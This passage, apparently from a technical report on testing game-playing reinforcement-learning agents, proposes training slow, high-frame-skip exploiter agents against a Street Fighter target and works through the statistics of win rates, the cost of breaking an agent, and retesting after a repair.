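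| Observation attack | Usually the target's weights | Low; one extra calculation per decision | Low in games, because opponents can't edit observations | Small changes of the tested kind don't disrupt the target |
| MADRID | Ability to play the target; control of starting situations; reference policies | Many short matches, but no new agent to train | Legal play from situations that may never arise | No reference policy clearly outperformed the target in the situations tried |
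| Fuzzing and failure search | Ability to run the target; control of starting situations; a way to recognise failure | Depends on how rare the failures are | Legal play from situations that may never arise | Few or no failures among the situations tried |
| Human experts | Ability to play the target | Few games, but skilled people's time | High, and people can often explain the weakness | These people found no reliable way to win in the games they played |
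| Ordinary exploiter | Ability to play the target many times; sometimes queries or weights | From hours on a few processor cores to thousands of GPU-days | High; legal play from a normal start | This algorithm found no winning strategy within its budget |
| High-frame-skip exploiter | *Inferred:* same as an ordinary exploiter | *Inferred:* lower for the same amount of game time, if decisions are expensive to compute | *Inferred:* high; legal play from a normal start | *Inferred:* training found no crude winning strategy; weaknesses that require quick reactions remain untested |

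## How to run the test and read its result

There is no standard way to run a high-frame-skip test. The protocol in the table is a proposal based on how researchers already train ordinary exploiters. Its numbers suit a Street Fighter target that chooses an action every 8 frames, which is the default in FightLadder.

| Part of the test | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Exploiters' frame skips | 8, 16, 32 and 64 |
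| Training runs | Five random seeds at each frame skip, so 20 exploiters |
| Training budget | 10 million decisions each, plus a comparison at 80 million frames each; record processor time |
| Choosing an exploiter | 200 games each, half on each side of the screen |
| Final score | 1,000 new games for the chosen exploiter |
| Checks | The same training against a built-in bot and a deliberately weakened copy of the target; games between the chosen exploiter and a third agent |

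### Setting up the runs

The test should include an exploiter at the target's usual frame skip of 8 as a baseline. If an exploiter with a frame skip of 64 wins, the target has a weakness, however the other exploiters perform. But only a comparison with the baseline can show whether slow control made the weakness easier to find or reduced the compute needed to find it.

The test should slow down only the exploiter. In the *Footsies* software by McDonald and colleagues, frame skip applies to the whole environment, so raising it would also slow the target and make it a different opponent. The reaction delay must also be a multiple of the frame skip, so at a frame skip of 60 it could be 0 or 60 frames but not the usual 8. A safer method is to keep the environment at the target's frame skip and repeat the exploiter's action for several steps, which is why the proposed values are all multiples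 of 8.

Ten million decisions take 80 million frames at a frame skip of 8 and 640 million at 64. If the learning rate is constant, a tester can save every exploiter at 80 million frames and use one set of runs to compare them both by decisions and by frames. In the PPO settings that Nguyen and colleagues used, the learning rate falls steadily over the run to a hundredth of its starting value. At 80 million frames, the exploiter with a frame skip of 64 would be only an eighth of the way through its run and still changing in large steps. A tester who uses those settings should train separate, shorter runs for the comparison by frames.

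Processor time needs to be recorded separately because the target also uses it. The target decides every 8 frames however rarely the exploiter does, so slow exploiters save less processor time against a neural network than against a scripted bot, and very little against a target that searches before each move.

Testers comparing several targets should give every exploiter the same training budget. Yu and colleagues gave each one 10,000 PPO updates and the same network design as its target. Even with equal budgets, a target may look robust only because this learner is bad at exploiting it.

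To isolate the effect of the longer planning horizon, the tester can add five exploiters with a frame skip of 8 and the discount raised from 0.94 to 0.992, so that they plan about as far ahead in seconds as the slowest exploiters.

### Choosing the best of 20

The tester should keep the best exploiter instead of averaging all 20. Holeček and Lisý keep the best of ten PPO runs per target because the maximum gives the tightest lower bound their budget allows. But luck tends to inflate the best score more when there are more exploiters to choose from.

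Suppose 20 exploiters each have a true win rate of 50% against the target, and each plays 20 games. The best of them will win about 14 games on average, or 71%. There is a 34% chance that at least one will win 15 or more, which would look like evidence of a weakness if the tester ignored the other 19. Choosing the most successful frame skip causes the same problem, even if the tester averages over seeds first.

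The games for the final score therefore need new random seeds, and the tester should fix their number in advance instead of stopping when the score looks good. Before comparing a search agent with ByteRL, Rubin chose the configuration, the seeds and a total of 10,000 games. The search agent won 51.35% of the games, with a 95% interval from 50.37% to 52.33%. With only 1,000 games, the uncertainty would have been about 3 percentage points either way, too much to show that the search agent was better.

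The same precaution would help explain the gap between the exploiter's peak and final win rates in Rubin's attack on ByteRL. Part of the gap may be luck, and part may be because further training made the exploiter worse. Saving the peak version and testing it on new games would show how much of the gap comes from each.

Playing more games reduces only some of the uncertainty. McDonald and colleagues trained three exploiters against each of five agents per training method, so each method had 15 exploiters but only five independently trained targets. Thousands more games would measure those five more precisely, but wouldn't show how exploitable a sixth agent trained the same way would be.

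### How much a win rate proves

A 95% exact interval, also called a Clopper–Pearson interval, gives the range of true win rates that are reasonably consistent with a result. It excludes a rate if that rate would produce a score at least as high, or at least as low, less than 2.5% of the time. If an exploiter wins all *n* of its games, the lower limit is the rate *p* for which

*p*ⁿ = 0.025, so *p* = 0.025^(1/*n*)

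With 20 games, this is 83%. If it loses all *n*, the upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/*n*), or 17% with 20 games.

| Exploiter's result | 95% exact interval for its true win rate |
|---|---|
| 20 wins in 20 games | 83% to 100% |
| 15 wins in 20 games | 51% to 91% |
| 0 wins in 20 games | 0% to 17% |
| 100 wins in 100 games | 96% to 100% |
| 60 wins in 100 games | 49.7% to 69.7% |
| 600 wins in 1,000 games | 57% to 63% |

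Twenty games are enough to confirm an overwhelming exploit, but even 60 wins in 100 games don't quite establish that an exploiter wins more than half the time.

Nguyen and colleagues report their perfect scores as 100% ± 2.6%, using an approximation called the Agresti–Coull interval. This interval is centred slightly closer to 50% than the observed rate, here at 98.2%, so its lower limit is 95.6%, which is close to the exact one. Subtracting 2.6 from 100 instead gives 97.4%, which is too high.

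These calculations treat every game as independent. If both players always choose their most probable action and every round starts the same way, 100 games may all be identical. Nguyen and colleagues added variety by having their agents sample an action at random in 1% of decisions. But an agent that decides once a second makes about 60 decisions in a one-minute round, so 55% of those rounds would contain no sampled decision. Any variety in them had to come from the bot, whose difficulty level changed from game to game. A test of a trained target should vary the starting positions and let the target choose its actions as it does in normal use, because a different selection method could play differently from the agent being tested.

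Turn order also affects the exploiter's win rate. Rubin's search agent won 54% to 56% of its games against ByteRL when it moved first and 46.6% when it moved second. An exploiter that always had the better turn order could win more than half its games without exploiting any weakness.

### What a win shows

If an exploiter wins clearly more than half of its games by legal play, with seats balanced and no draws, the target is exploitable. Testing the exploiter against a third agent helps show whether the exploiter is simply a better player than the target, as games against amateurs did for the KataGo exploiter.

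Suppose the exploiter wins 90% of its games against the target, and the target wins 80% against a third agent. Elo ratings based on these results would predict that the exploiter beats the third agent 97% of the time. If the exploiter wins only 20% of those games, the target has a specific weakness that the third agent lacks.

The third agent should be trained with a different method from the target, since another version of the target may share its weakness. A built-in bot is also a poor choice, because the repeated action that beats the target may beat the bot too. If the exploiter beats every third agent the tester tries, the exploiter may be strong, or the agents may all have the same weakness. The tester could then find out which by watching the games or asking a competent person to play against the exploiter.

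### What a failure shows

An exploiter may lose because the target is robust or because the exploiter learned badly, and playing more games can't show which. After 0 wins in 20 games, the 17% upper limit on the win rate applies only to that exploiter, and a different one might win every game.

An exploiter that trains poorly can make its target look more robust than it is. In the nine rounds of attack and defence in Go, the exploiters from the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds did fairly badly against the versions of KataGo they had trained to beat, but the ninth exploiter beat all of those versions. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier exploiters had got stuck during training and that their targets were no more robust than the final one.

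Holeček and Lisý mark an exploiter as inadequate if it scores less against the target than the target does against itself, because a copy of the target would have done better. In an even game without draws, that means winning less than 50%. This check works at the target's usual frame skip but not at 64, where the exploiter may be unable to copy the target and a 30% win rate could be the best possible. Comparing frame skips provides another check. If an exploiter at 64 wins 70% of games and one at 8 wins 40%, the one at 8 is inadequate, because it could have played the same way as the one at 64.

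A tester can also try the exploiter on a target with a known weakness. *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* (2026), a study of agents that learn to bid in takeover auctions, did this in a version of its game small enough for exact calculation. It mixed an equilibrium policy with random play in different proportions to create policies of known exploitability, then measured how much of that exploitability trained exploiters recovered. When exploiters found nothing in a larger game, the study concluded that exploitability was below the smallest amount they could detect. This assumes the exploiters learned as well in the larger game as in the small one.

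In Street Fighter, the tester could alter a copy of the target so that it never blocks low attacks, and check whether the exploiters discover this. The built-in Ryu bot is another target with a known weakness, since agents that decide once a second have already learned to beat it. If the exploiters fail these checks, their losses to the real target are almost no evidence that it is robust. If they pass, they can at least find weaknesses about as obvious as those.

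Using several kinds of learner makes it less likely that all of them fail for the same reason. In *Mean-Field Diffuser*, Li, Wang and Jin (2026) used the best of three exploiters in games with up to 10,000 agents, where a single exploiter faced many copies of the same policy. One exploiter trained with PPO and another with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that also makes rewarded actions more probable. The third looked one step ahead and chose the action with the highest estimated value. All three trained until further training changed their results by less than 1%, and the researchers then measured them over 1,000 episodes.

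PPO and the one-step method each recovered at least 94% of what REINFORCE gained. This close agreement makes a failure specific to one algorithm less likely, but it doesn't show that the best of the three was close to a true best response, because all three could have missed the same strategy. For the frame-skip test, evolution would be a useful second method alongside PPO because it has already worked with very long holds in Atari games.

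With the checks in place, the comparison between frame skips can have four outcomes.

| Slow exploiters | Exploiters at the usual frame skip | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Win | Win | The target has a weakness that needs no fast reactions; the budgets show which test was cheaper |
| Win | Lose | The target has a weakness that the ordinary test missed |
| Lose | Win | The target has a weakness that may require quick or precise timing |
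| Lose | Lose | Neither test found a weakness within its budget |

The second outcome would be the best evidence for Nguyen and colleagues' proposal, especially if it held for several targets and at equal processor time.

### The cost of breaking an agent

Many trained agents lose nearly every game to an exploiter with enough training, so final win rates often can't rank them. Another measure is how much training the exploiter needed. Adapting a definition by Tseng and colleagues, the cost of breaking a target π at a win rate *q* is

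cost(π, *q*) = min over training methods *m* of the compute that *m* needs to produce an exploiter that wins at least a share *q* of games against π

Tseng and colleagues also require that the exploiter use no more compute per move than the target. A successful run gives only an upper limit on the resources an attack needs, because nobody can try every training method and an untried one might need fewer.

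The threshold *q* should be well above 50%. In an even game, an attacker who has the target's weights can copy it and win half the games without any training. An attacker without the weights could repeat the target's original training, so reaching 50% should never take more training than the target did.

Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, used this kind of measure to test a defence in *Laser Tag*, a game where two players move around a grid and score points by hitting each other with a beam. They trained some agents by self-play for 25 million steps and others against populations of up to 80 opponents. They trained five agents each way, and three exploiters against each agent.

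The exploiters needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to start outscoring the self-play agents, and almost twice as many to start outscoring agents that had trained with 80 opponents. All 80 opponents had to train for as long as the agent itself, so this defence took 81 times the training of one agent but less than doubled the number of steps an attack needed.

The exploiters kept training for 50 million steps, and by the end the ranking had reversed, so that the self-play agents looked more robust. The exploiters' average score against the self-play agents had begun to fall after about 20 million steps, while their score against the other agents kept rising. An attacker would keep the exploiter from before the decline, so the amount of training needed for the first success is a better guide to robustness here than the final score.

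In *Simple Push*, a game in which one player has to guess the other's destination from its movements, exploiters at first did no better than ordinary opponents. Czempin and Gleave then added a channel through which the players could send each other symbols that had no effect on the game. Exploiters succeeded against agents trained in this new version when there were 50 or more possible symbols, but failed when there were fewer than 25. An apparently harmless addition to what an agent observes can therefore make it exploitable, so a finding of robustness in one version of a game may not hold in another.

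For slow exploiters, the tester can record the first saved version that passes a chosen win rate, say 75%, and confirm the result on new games. The reported computing time should include failed runs. If one seed in five succeeds within 20 processor-hours, an attacker who stops every run at 20 hours should expect to use about 100 processor-hours to get one success.

### When a bizarre opponent matters

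Depending on who chooses the opponents, losing to one that holds a kick for a second at a time can matter, even if a developer thinks no sensible opponent would play that way.

In open play, anyone can try any strategy and copy one that works. A weakness that appears in one match in 10,000 today may appear in every match after somebody posts a video of it. Slow exploiters' strategies are a particular concern because a person can easily carry them out. An exploiter that reacts on every frame may win in ways no human could imitate, and a developer whose agent plays only people has better reason to dismiss those wins.

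The objection is weakest where opponents can benefit from making the agent fail. Czempin and Gleave give automated trading and driving as examples. The objection also fails when a developer claims that an agent has mastered a game or is better than any human, because such claims cover unusual opponents too.

Tseng and colleagues propose a standard that helps with this last case. Suppose an observer who knows what is about to happen can hand some of the agent's decisions to a person of ordinary skill who doesn't know. If that person would consistently and intentionally get a much better result, the agent has failed in a way that people wouldn't. In Street Fighter, a tester could give an ordinary player the target's controls while the exploiter repeats its attack. If the player easily blocks and punishes the attack, its strangeness doesn't excuse the target's failure. If the player also loses,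 the attack may simply be good.

The weakness may matter much less for an agent that plays only known opponents, such as a practice partner inside a studio or a baseline for comparing algorithms. In a single-player game, finding the computer's weaknesses can be part of the fun. Designers may still care about odd behaviour that never makes the agent lose a match. McDonald and colleagues point out that an agent that won't approach a stationary opponent may disappoint a game designer, although staying away may make the agent harder to exploit.

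### Testing again after a repair

If a developer retrains the target until it beats the old exploiter, the repair has worked against one fixed strategy, because the exploiter stayed frozen during the repair. With further training, the exploiter may win again, as exploiters did against the repaired versions of KataGo.

The tester should therefore freeze the repaired target and train new exploiters against it, some continuing from the old exploiter and others starting from scratch, to look for both variations on the old attack and new ones. Comparing the training needed to beat the target before and after the repair shows how much the repair helped. If the first success took 2 million frames before and 60 million afterwards, the target is harder to exploit even though exploiters still beat it. The tester should also run matches against ordinary opponents, in case the repair made the target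 worse at normal play.

A developer could also include slow exploiters in every training run, as league training does with ordinary exploiters. The target would then face many crude strategies before the test, so passing it would be weaker evidence of general robustness. If the developer kept some frame skips and learning algorithms out of training, the tester would still have exploiters that the target had not trained against.
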